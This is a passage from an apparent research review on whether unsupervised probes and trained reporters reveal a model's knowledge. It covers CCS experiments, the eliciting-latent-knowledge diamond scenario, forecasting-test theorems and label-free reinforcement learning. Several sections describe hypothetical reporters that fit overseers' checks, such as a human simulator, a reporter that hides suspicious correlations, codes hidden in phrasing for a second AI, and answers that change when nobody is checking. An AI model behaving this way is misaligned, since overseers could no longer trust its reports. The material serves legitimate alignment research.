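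This measurement needs no labels, so it could be used to warn that CCS may be unreliable. In the Amazon reviews, one direction was clearly stronger than the rest, and CCS worked reliably. In the data sets where CCS varied from run to run, several directions had similar strength. But finding a single strong direction isn't enough to tell which feature it follows. When every prompt includes Alice's verdict, her opinion might well produce a single strong direction, just as truth would. Schouten and Bloem identified the mood feature in COPA by reading extreme examples, which works only for features that people can recognize.

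### Stress tests of newer methods

Canavan and colleagues extended the tests to more methods and more realistic data. For the experiments on distracting features, they used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Some of their methods read the model's activations, as CCS and PCA do, while others used only its output, for example by asking it directly. One of the latter, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, puts the model's own answers into the prompt as examples for the next round.

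They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe learns from correct labels on an easy task and then judges a harder one. The easy task was to judge whether statements comparing the size of two numbers were true. For unsupervised probes, the team used the true labels to choose which end of the scale meant "true", so the results depend partly on information a real overseer would lack.

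In the first test, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The team gave one of the solutions, chosen at random, a distracting feature:

| Feature added to a random solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with its answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

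The model therefore ignored some irrelevant features but not others. A professor's agreement is normally good evidence, which may be why it misled the model most. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that can check the arithmetic step by step might rely less on the professor's agreement, but the experiment did not test that.

Other tests used features already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. All the methods predicted political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt was about political leaning, and all except the ensembles of PCA probes still did so when the prompt was about factual correctness.

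Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all the methods except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched its toxicity about as well as, or better than, its explicitness. Easy-to-hard probes failed this way in both tests, although they had learned from correct labels. Salience can thus mislead a partly supervised method when its labels come from a different task.

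### Unbalanced training data

The normalization step of CCS also depends on the training set containing both correct and incorrect claims. If every claim is correct, every text that affirms a claim is true and every text that denies one is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the effect of truth along with the effect of the final word. The same should happen if every claim is incorrect.

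Canavan and colleagues confirmed only half of this prediction. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct. To the team's surprise, they did as well or better when all the solutions were incorrect. The argument about averages is too simple, and an overseer could not rely on it to predict how much an unbalanced set will lower accuracy.

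The earlier result on computer commands fits the prediction better, because no unsupervised method ranked safe and malicious sequences well after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. Easy-to-hard generalization avoids the problem because it never uses the unbalanced set. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data.

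Even these scores may be inflated. The team built the data from recordings of AI agents, and 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command from a weaker model, while none of the malicious sequences did. A detector could do better than chance by recognizing the weaker model's commands, regardless of their purpose.

When Canavan and colleagues tested CCS on a mix of mathematics and political value judgments, in one case it separated the examples by the data set they came from. Mathematics solutions are very easy to tell apart from political statements, and the team concedes that such a mixture is unrealistic.

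### Ensembles and easy examples

Besides letting the predictors in an ensemble vote, Canavan and colleagues tried weighting them by how well each one ranked the easy number comparisons. Under their formula, a predictor whose ranking score is 0.2 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight. They also trained single probes using both the CCS loss and the labeled easy examples.

These methods sometimes did better than the older ones, but none succeeded in all the tests. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to resist political leaning on LIAR.

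Reducing the influence of salient directions is evidently not enough to recover the truth. Two further attempts tried this. One rescaled the predictors in an ensemble to have equal variance on the training set, which should stop high-variance directions from dominating. This made the results worse on the problems with a professor's opinion. Low-variance directions probably contain a lot of noise, so giving them more influence can also cause errors. The other attempt used a method by Laurito and colleagues that sorts activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately to remove distracting features. This did not noticeably improve the results.

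### Disputes about the evidence

One objection is that many of the distractions are artificial. This is fair for "Banana" and "Shed", and largely fair for Alice's view, which clearly affected T5-FLAN-XXL only after the prompt repeated it several times. The objection applies much less to political leaning in LIAR or mood in COPA, which nobody inserted. But the natural cases are few, and apart from the company feature in T5-11B, they come from models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may represent truth more strongly relative to other features, but they may also represent other people's opinions more strongly.

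A more serious problem is that researchers have often inferred salience from the result. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's agreement did more damage than punctuation because it is more salient to the model, but their evidence that it is more salient is that it did more damage. If any feature that a method learns counts as the most salient one, the view can't be wrong. A proper test would rank the features of a data set by some measure, such as variance, and predict, before running each method, which feature it would learn. Schouten and Bloem come closest, because their measure needs no labels and indicates where CCS will be unstable. Farquhar and colleagues' plots of the main directions in the activations also give some independent evidence. But in the experiment with Alice's implied opinion, the plots showed distinct clusters for her opinion as well as for the topic, and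 PCA and k-means still gave mostly correct answers.

Richer consistency checks might also exclude the wrong features. CCS checks only negation, and Canavan and colleagues did not study stricter rules or methods that retrain the model. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of internal coherence maximization because earlier work had found that bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate with much less compute. Qiu and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which coherence-based measures were better proxies for truthfulness than a language model judge's verdicts.

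Farquhar and colleagues expect richer checks to rule out trivial distractions such as random words but not the beliefs of simulated people. They think a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, so they doubt Burns's hypothesis that only a few truth-like features exist.

Some later evidence suggests that models represent such beliefs separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models that play characters from past eras. A probe that separated what people of an era believed from what they would have rejected was nearly perpendicular to a probe for truth, so a linear probe can in principle distinguish an era's beliefs from the facts. But the researchers trained their truth probe on statements already labeled true or false, and they warn that it may track how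 coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

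## The view that a capable learner fits the checks themselves

A learner that follows a salient feature passes the checks because that feature happens to satisfy them. Some researchers worry that a learner could pass more directly, by basing its answers on what the checks will accept. Suppose an overseer verifies only that a model flags about 10% of 10,000 transactions as fraudulent. A model that ignores the transactions and flags each one with a probability of 10% will flag 1,000, give or take about 30, and pass. Its answers form a check-fitting labeling, because they depend on the check and not on the facts of each transaction.

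Anyone who looked into a few of the flagged transactions would catch this model. The worry is that a more capable learner could fit much more demanding checks in the same way.

### Selection and purpose

This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that training selects labels that fit the checks because they score at least as well as the true labels. This requires that the model can compute those labels and that the training procedure doesn't favor the true ones for some other reason, such as simplicity. The model does not need to represent that anyone is checking.

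The other claim is that a model that understands the checks will fit them on purpose. This requires much more of the learner, which has to represent what the checks are, recognize when they apply, and have some goal that passing them serves. Such a model could also pass checks that played no part in its training and answer differently when nobody was checking. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility for models that reason about how to get a low loss. A powerful model of this kind could probably tell which inputs would never appear in training, and its answers to those might be very bad.

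### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues built their argument around an imaginary vault that holds a diamond and is operated by an AI system. The system's main part is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera.

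To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The two networks may look very different. A person's might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

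- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks for the point that holds the diamond and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, computes what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give the same output on every training case that people judge correctly, but when a fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator outputs "No" and the human simulator outputs "Yes". If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

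More informed labels help only up to a point. The developers could ask someone to plan a break-in and then label the footage of it. If the vault's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, the planner knows which one she used, but an observer may not think to look for it. Her labels would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could simulate an observer who looks for all hundred, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

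### Adding consistency checks

A human simulator handles each case separately, so an overseer might expose it by comparing its answers across cases. Christiano and colleagues work through an example in which a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Normally there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that someone tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences have a property X, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory. People can see X but don't know that it raises the chance of tampering to 49%.

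With X, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely, and either explanation makes the other unnecessary. Over many cases with X, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defense about 25% of the time, and almost never both, although independent events with those rates would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defense in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence implies. An overseer could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers show this strange negative correlation.

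Training against this penalty might produce the direct translator or a reporter that hides the correlation. Such a reporter could start with the human simulator's probabilities, search for pairs of events whose correlation would look suspicious, and shift the probabilities to cancel that correlation without changing the predicted footage.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy like this always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually need other criteria, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. For example, exclusive-or checks on every pair of bits don't rule out the reading in which every bit is reversed. The extra work depends mainly on the model of human reasoning, so if the predictor is large enough, hiding the correlation could take less computation than translating honestly.

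They call this argument "very far from watertight". An overseer can randomly choose which cases to compare, so a dishonest reporter might have to prepare for an enormous number of combinations. Answering honestly could then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

### The predictor's state as a random seed

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* described further attempts to penalize the human simulator. The center, where Christiano and colleagues had written their report, had offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it has worked out but people can't see, and received 197 proposals.

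One group of proposals used the fact that different events can produce identical footage. If the diamond is safe in one case and a hacker has faked the footage in another, the human simulator must give the same answers in both because its answers depend only on the footage, while the direct translator's answers differ. Developers could therefore reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

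The center's counterexample is a reporter that gives varied answers without translating anything. It works as follows:

1. The reporter takes the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor.
2. Like the human simulator, it computes which possible worlds fit the footage and how probable a person would consider each one.
3. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random-looking choices, and draws one of these worlds according to the person's probabilities.
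4. It answers the questions as if that world were the real one.

The answers agree with each other and with the footage because they all describe a single possible world. They also change with the predictor's state, because a new state gives a new seed. In the training cases, people are sure of the answer, so every world they consider possible gives the same answer, and the reporter can draw one at random and still match their answer.

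But the answers contain no information about the diamond beyond what the footage shows. Suppose people think, correctly, that 3% of videos showing a safe diamond are fakes. Given 1,000 such videos, the reporter will describe about 30 as fakes, so its total will be about right. If its draws are unrelated to which videos are fake, it will correctly identify only about one of the 30 fakes on average.

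This counterexample applies only if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. The random-seed reporter is then simpler and faster too, because using the state as a seed adds little work to the simulation. If translating is simpler and faster, a preference for simple or fast reporters would favor the truthful one.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers only if they were useful, for example if they helped a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. Random-looking answers would help little, since recovering a seed from them can be very hard. But a reporter could share a code with the second AI and hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent would block the simplest codes. The reporter would then have to encode the information in its choice of which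 possible world to describe, which the center acknowledged may take too much computation. The center called the assumption that such encoding is feasible substantive and pessimistic, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only under it.

### A causal formalization

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem and prove theorems about it. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the agent's score. The arrows show what causes what and which facts the agent can observe when it decides. In their setting, the agent answers a question about a fact, an evaluator makes its own best guess about that fact, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the guess and 0 otherwise.

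They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. An agent is robustly capable over a range of situations if it gets the best possible expected score in each one. An evaluation simulator, their generalization of the human simulator, gives the answer the evaluator believes.

The first of the two main results is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who always overlooks a certain kind of bug makes learnable mistakes, while one who occasionally presses the wrong key may not. The result holds because the agent is scored on agreement with the evaluator, so where the verdict and the truth predictably differ, its best strategy is to give the verdict.

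The theorem assumes an agent that gets the best possible score. A real model might not learn a rare mistake. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that developers could find the few training examples that favor the human simulator and relabel or discard them.

The other result assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere. The goals "state the most probable answer" and "match the evaluator" then lead to the same behavior in training. An agent that always pursues the second goal, called an evaluation simulator, gets a perfect training score but gives dishonest answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong. A training strategy that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

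The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A learner with a known inductive bias toward honest answers would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply. The result rules out certainty based only on correct feedback, but it does not establish how likely a model is to become a simulator.

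More encouragingly, Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. All these results assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the problem of translating between different concepts, which is central to the diamond example.

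### Calibrated forecasts from someone who knows nothing

Economists and statisticians had already studied a similar problem with human experts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration is an aggregate constraint because it compares each group of forecasts with how often it rained on those days.

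Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain for each wet day and 0% for each dry one, and another announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first forecaster's average squared error is 0 and the second's is 0.25, a difference that calibration doesn't measure.

The forecaster who always announces 50% still has to know that half the days are wet. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can do without even this. Over *t* days, her calibration score is

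Σ (*n*(*p*)/*t*) · (ρ(*p*) − *p*)²,

where the sum covers every forecast *p* that she uses, *n*(*p*) is the number of days on which she uses it, and ρ(*p*) is the share of those days on which it rains. Perfect calibration gives a score of zero.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can always defeat her by making it rain whenever she announces a chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Each of her forecasts is then at least 50 percentage points away from the rate of rain, so her score never falls below 0.25.

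She can avoid this by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (2011) outline a proof in *Calibration*, a review of the subject, by treating forecasting as a game against this opponent, whom they call Nature:

1. Fix the number of days *t* and let the forecaster announce only 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1. Each side then has a finite number of strategies. The forecaster wants a low calibration score and Nature wants a high one.
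2. Suppose Nature has to reveal the probability with which it will choose each sequence of weather. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and announce it rounded to the nearest 1/*k*. If *t* is much larger than *k*³, her expected score is at most 1/*k*.
3. By the minimax theorem, when two players with opposed interests can both randomize in a finite game, neither gains from learning the other's probabilities in advance. The forecaster therefore has a single randomized strategy that keeps her expected score at or below 1/*k* for every possible sequence of weather.

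With *k* = 10, she can keep her expected score at 0.1 or lower if she forecasts for many more than 1,000 days. Her strategy uses past weather and the definition of calibration, but no meteorology.

Stricter comparisons don't necessarily help. An inspector might compare forecasts with outcomes only on even-numbered days, or only after a dry day. According to Foster and Vohra, a forecaster can eventually satisfy every such rule that a computer program could apply. This guarantees only that past forecasts will have matched the frequencies, not that the next forecasts will match what is about to happen.

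### Any finite test that accepts true forecasts

In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) extended the result from calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and rarely rejects someone who announces the true probabilities. If the test accepts true forecasts with a probability of at least 95%, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can also pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the outcomes.

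A ten-day test of a forecaster who says 50% every day shows part of the reason. If each day's weather were a fair coin flip, her forecasts would be true and all 1,024 sequences of wet and dry days would be equally likely. A test that wrongly rejects true forecasts at most 5% of the time can therefore reject her on at most 51 sequences. She passes on at least 973, whether or not the weather resembles a coin flip.

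Nature could still choose one of the 51, so the forecaster has to randomize. In Sandroni's game, she wins if she passes the test. Nature chooses a process that generates the weather, possibly at random from several. A random choice among processes is itself a process, with its own probability of rain each day. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, she could announce those probabilities, which would be true forecasts, and the test would have to accept them at least 95% of the time. Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which covers infinite sets of strategies, then implies that she has a randomized strategy that does equally well without knowing what Nature will do.

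Keeping the test secret may not prevent this. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and that if each of those tests accepts the truth, the random mixture does too. But the forecaster would need to know the candidate tests and how likely each one was.

The theorems show that a forecaster can fit the checks even when the inspector sees every outcome, far more than an overseer who sees only totals. But they rely on the forecaster seeing every outcome too. If she never learned what the weather had been, her forecasts would follow the same pattern in a place where it always rains and in one where it never does, so she could not be calibrated in both. A model that labels a batch of instances without feedback is in the same position, though it may have received plenty of feedback in training.

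### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on how much the forecaster can compute. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed in 2009 that this matters, using a test in which a sequence of zeros and ones represents a number followed by its possible factors. As Foster and Vohra describe it, the test rejects anyone who didn't assign a high probability to a correct list of factors when one appears. A forecaster who knows the process knows which factors are coming, while one who doesn't has to calculate them from the number.

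Multiplying 59 by 61 to get 3,599 is easy, but recovering the two factors takes longer. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no known factoring method is fast on an ordinary computer, and much commercial encryption depends on this. The test runs in time proportional to the length of the sequence. A check that takes little computation to run can therefore take a great deal to pass without knowledge. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be skeptical of a forecaster who is vastly more complicated than the simple test she passes.

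Comparing rival experts can also expose ignorance. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a test for two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities. It works like a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities the two experts gave to what happened. If it rains every other day, an expert who correctly predicts ten days with certainty gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, while one who always announces 50% gives it 1/1,024. The test reaches any desired accuracy within a fixed time.

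Comparing two experts' forecasts to find the one who knows the truth works only if one of them does. According to Foster and Vohra, if neither does, both can invent forecasts that pass the comparison. An ignorant expert is also better placed to pass if she knows exactly how her rival will forecast, because the comparison then becomes like any other test known in advance.

A test can also avoid Sandroni's theorem by accepting only certain kinds of theory. His proof requires that a mixture of possible processes also be a possible process, and this can fail when the test allows only a restricted class. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and two colleagues designed such a test for processes that a forecaster can learn from data within a limited time. The forecaster has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. Someone who knows the process can do this, but an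 uninformed forecaster restricted to the same class can't pass. However, the test will reject true forecasts of any process outside the class, so the inspector must already know something about the world.

An inspector could also ask what the expert would have forecast if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) report in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that some tests defeat ignorant forecasters, but only by using these hypothetical forecasts. Shmaya proves that, under a mild mathematical condition, an ignorant expert can pass any test that considers only the actual forecasts and outcomes. Developers can run a model on as many hypothetical inputs as they want, so they have information that an inspector of human forecasts usually lacks. Having this information doesn't make a reliable test practical, since one of the tests that Foster and Vohra discuss may take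 extremely long to reject an ignorant forecaster.

### Whether check-fitting is cheaper than the truth

The amount of computation each kind of answer requires also matters in the diamond example. A direct translator seems simpler than a human simulator because it only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, and the simulator doesn't.

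Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. They imagine people who can see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. A direct translator needs an object's exact pattern of cells to recognize it, whereas a human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. If the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

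Penalizing computing time gives the direct translator a better chance. A human simulator must work through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues consider their objection to this penalty weaker than their earlier objections, because it assumes that the training questions never require difficult reasoning about what people would believe.

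What people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and plans to steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could say "safe" immediately, without waiting for the predictor to work out what the thief does.

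If the predictor already models human behavior, the reporter could reuse that part and simulate people with even less computation. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that some other check-fitting strategies are computationally feasible. One proposal is to compress the predictor's state so that the result can be used to answer many questions but doesn't reveal what a person would see. A dishonest system could defeat this by encoding a person's beliefs very efficiently, but the obvious way to do so requires listing every possible world. The center expects the best practical compression to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. A trained model might likewise give true answers to some questions and check-fitting answers to the rest.

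### What the learner must know about the checks

A model can learn information about the checks from training without representing them as checks. If human labels determine the loss, the model learns to predict those labels, including their errors. If the loss also penalizes inconsistency, the model learns to give answers that avoid the penalty. Only checks that affect training can shape the model this way, so a reporter that hides the correlation caused by property X has an advantage only if training penalizes that correlation.

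Checks that developers apply only after training are harder to fit. A model could pass them only by luck, because they resemble the training checks, or because it has inferred what they are likely to be. The forecasting theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, since the ignorant forecaster builds its strategy around it. A language model may have read descriptions of common tests, so it is more likely to infer the checks than a small classifier trained only on totals. But it would not learn from those descriptions which cases an overseer will compare.

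### From a possible strategy to a learned one

The minimax proofs show that a successful strategy exists, but not that any training procedure would find it. With ten days and eleven allowed forecasts, the forecaster in Foster and Vohra's game has 11¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies, one for each way of assigning a forecast to every possible history. Simpler methods exist for calibration, but the general theorem doesn't provide one for an arbitrary test.

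The argument about the diamond has a similar limit because of how Christiano and colleagues evaluate training methods. One side proposes a method, and the other looks for a conceivable situation in which it would fail. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely. This suits researchers who want a method that works in the worst case, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that one exists. But researchers can't infer from a list of such failures how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

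The experiments in which CCS probes learned Alice's opinion aren't evidence of human simulation, because nothing in the CCS loss referred to Alice or rewarded agreement with her. The probes found a prominent feature that happened to be someone's opinion. When the people whose opinion is prominent also supply the checks, fitting the checks and following a prominent feature predict the same answers, and an experimenter can separate the two explanations only by changing the checks. If the overseers start to accept different answers to the same inputs, a model that fits the checks should change its answers after retraining, whereas a model that follows a prominent feature should keep them as long as that feature still passes. A model that gives the right answers should also keep them as long as the new checks accept the truth, so the experimenter has to choose questions whose right answers are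 already known. Experiments in which stronger optimization produced consistent wrong answers come closer to such a test.

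## What decides which fitting labeling a model learns

The three views agree that many labelings can pass the same checks but disagree about which of them training favors. A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose training gives each labeling *f* a weight proportional to

P(*f*) · exp(−β · L(*f*)).

P(*f*) is the weight the learner's inductive bias gives labeling *f* before any checks apply. L(*f*) is the labeling's loss, such as the share of checks it fails, and the training pressure β sets how strongly that loss counts. We can read a labeling's share of the total weight as the probability that training produces it.

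The formula is exact when reinforcement learning maximizes a reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, which is a common setting. The best new probability of each answer is then its old probability times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) uses this result for the answers to a single prompt. Its β is the strength of the penalty, the inverse of the β here. Extending the formula to whole labelings is a simplification, because real training moves in small steps and may never reach the labeling with the highest weight.

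On the hopeful view, the intended labeling has a high P, or the checks are varied enough to give other labelings a high loss. On the salience view, P is higher for a labeling that follows a conspicuous feature. The third view depends more on L, because if the checks contain errors, the intended labeling will fail some of them, while a labeling that fits the checks can pass them all.

### An illustrative example

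Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior weight is 2⁻¹² for a labeling that follows a salient feature, 2⁻²⁰ for the intended labeling and 2⁻⁴⁰ for a check-fitting one.

If all three labelings pass every check, their losses are zero, so β makes no difference. The salient labeling is then favored over the intended one by 2⁸ to 1 (256 to 1), however long training continues.

If the overseer adds a check that raises the salient labeling's loss to 0.1, the intended labeling takes the lead once exp(0.1β) exceeds 256, at a β of about 55.

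Errors in the checks can reverse this success. If they give the intended labeling a loss of 0.02 while the check-fitting one still has a loss of zero, the check-fitting labeling overtakes it when exp(0.02β) exceeds 2²⁰. This requires a β of

20 · ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 690.

The table combines both changes, with losses of 0.1 for the salient labeling, 0.02 for the intended one and zero for the check-fitting one.

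| Training pressure β | Salient | Intended | Check-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 7.9% | 92.1% | under 0.001% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 700 | under 0.001% | 47% | 53% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The intended labeling leads only when β is between about 70 and 690. More accurate checks would widen this range. If errors gave the intended labeling a loss of only 0.002, the check-fitting labeling would not overtake it until β reached about 6,900.

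The example has only one labeling of each kind, but there can be very many wrong labelings. About a million wrong labelings that fit the check, each with a prior weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, would together weigh as much as the intended one. So a wrong result can be likely even when each wrong labeling has a low weight.

### Random and systematic errors

The check-fitting labeling gains from errors that it can predict. Random errors have a different effect. If each check gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, regardless of the case, a labeling's expected loss changes from L to

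ε + (1 − 2ε) · L.

Random errors at a rate ε below one half shrink the differences in loss between labelings but don't change which labeling has the lowest loss. With 20% random errors, the salient labeling's disadvantage falls from 0.1 to 0.06, so β must reach about 92 instead of 55 for the intended labeling to overtake it. A large network could memorize random errors in its training cases, but this would not help it on new cases.

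In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. They define *J* as the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model of training, correct answers become more common when *J* is positive and less common when it is negative. Errors that leave *J* above zero mainly slow learning. If the checker reverses each verdict with probability ε, *J* equals 1 − 2ε, the same factor as in the formula above. When they trained a small language model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy improved for positive *J* and declined for negative *J*.

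### A preference for simple functions

Even before training, a network can be more likely to compute some functions than others. For example, suppose a unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, all seven are negative with a probability of 1/128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. If we chose uniformly from all possible functions, the probability of getting this one would be about 3 in 10³⁹. No choice of weights makes the unit output 1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are 1.

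In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported a similar bias in deep networks. Randomly chosen weights produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues took up the subject in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), whose title refers to the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A learner needs a strong preference for simple functions to follow this principle, because complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones.

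Simplicity favors the intended labeling over an arbitrary list of answers that happens to match the totals. It doesn't separate the intended labeling from its reverse, which needs only one extra "not". It may favor a wrong feature, since a rule such as "the prompt ends in 'Banana'" is simpler than any rule for judging film reviews. But for a pretrained language model, a complicated concept it already represents, such as politeness, may be simpler to specify than the number of letters in a sentence.

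### Features that are easy to learn

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and colleagues use artificial data to separately control a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Because they set availability themselves, they don't have to infer it from whether a model learned the feature.

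In tasks with both numerical data and images, deep nonlinear networks relied on shortcuts more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Hermann and colleagues also derive a theory that predicts availability can outweigh predictivity. In the weighting formula, availability raises P and predictivity lowers L. With the numbers in the table, the more available feature gets more weight despite its higher loss when β is below about 70.

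A later paper, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), suggests that P and L are less independent than the formula assumes. It measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one input changes a network's output on another. Shortcuts that were more strongly correlated with the true label had higher measured availability.

The measure also has trouble with several shortcuts at once. The paper uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Because most of the birds were land birds, guessing "land bird" became a second shortcut. If a network learns one shortcut early and another later, the measure can't detect the later one, so an overseer who removed the most obvious shortcut could still miss the next.

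### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Label-free reinforcement learning can be used to study increasing training pressure. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each solution used for training receives a reward of 1 if it agrees with that label and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on agreement with the group, and nobody checks whether any of the solutions is correct.

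The method, called test-time reinforcement learning, greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, which has 500 easier problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The mathematics results support the hopeful view, especially since the trained model's answers were, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority votes.

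Training on majority labels worked on the AIME even though only 37% of those labels were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Even when the majority label was wrong, most of the wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward.

The 92% is also an aggregate, and it can hide the errors that matter. Suppose that, of 64 solutions, five agree on one wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 58 each give a different wrong answer. The rewards are right for 58 of the 64, or 91%, but all five rewarded solutions are wrong and the only correct one gets no reward. Rad and colleagues' measure, *J*, is 0 − 5/63, or about −0.08, so training on this question alone would make the correct answer rarer.

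That slightly negative value also suggests why training can succeed overall. When the most common answer is right, the vote accepts every correct solution and no wrong one, so *J* is 1. When wrong answers are widely scattered, a wrong majority does comparatively little damage at first. If what the model learns from one question carries over to others, the questions with correct majorities can outweigh those with wrong ones.

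*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for this kind of explanation in whole batches of questions. It asks whether the differences between majority-vote rewards and correct rewards share a component. If they did not, the errors from different questions would tend to cancel when training averages their effects.

### From agreement to collapse

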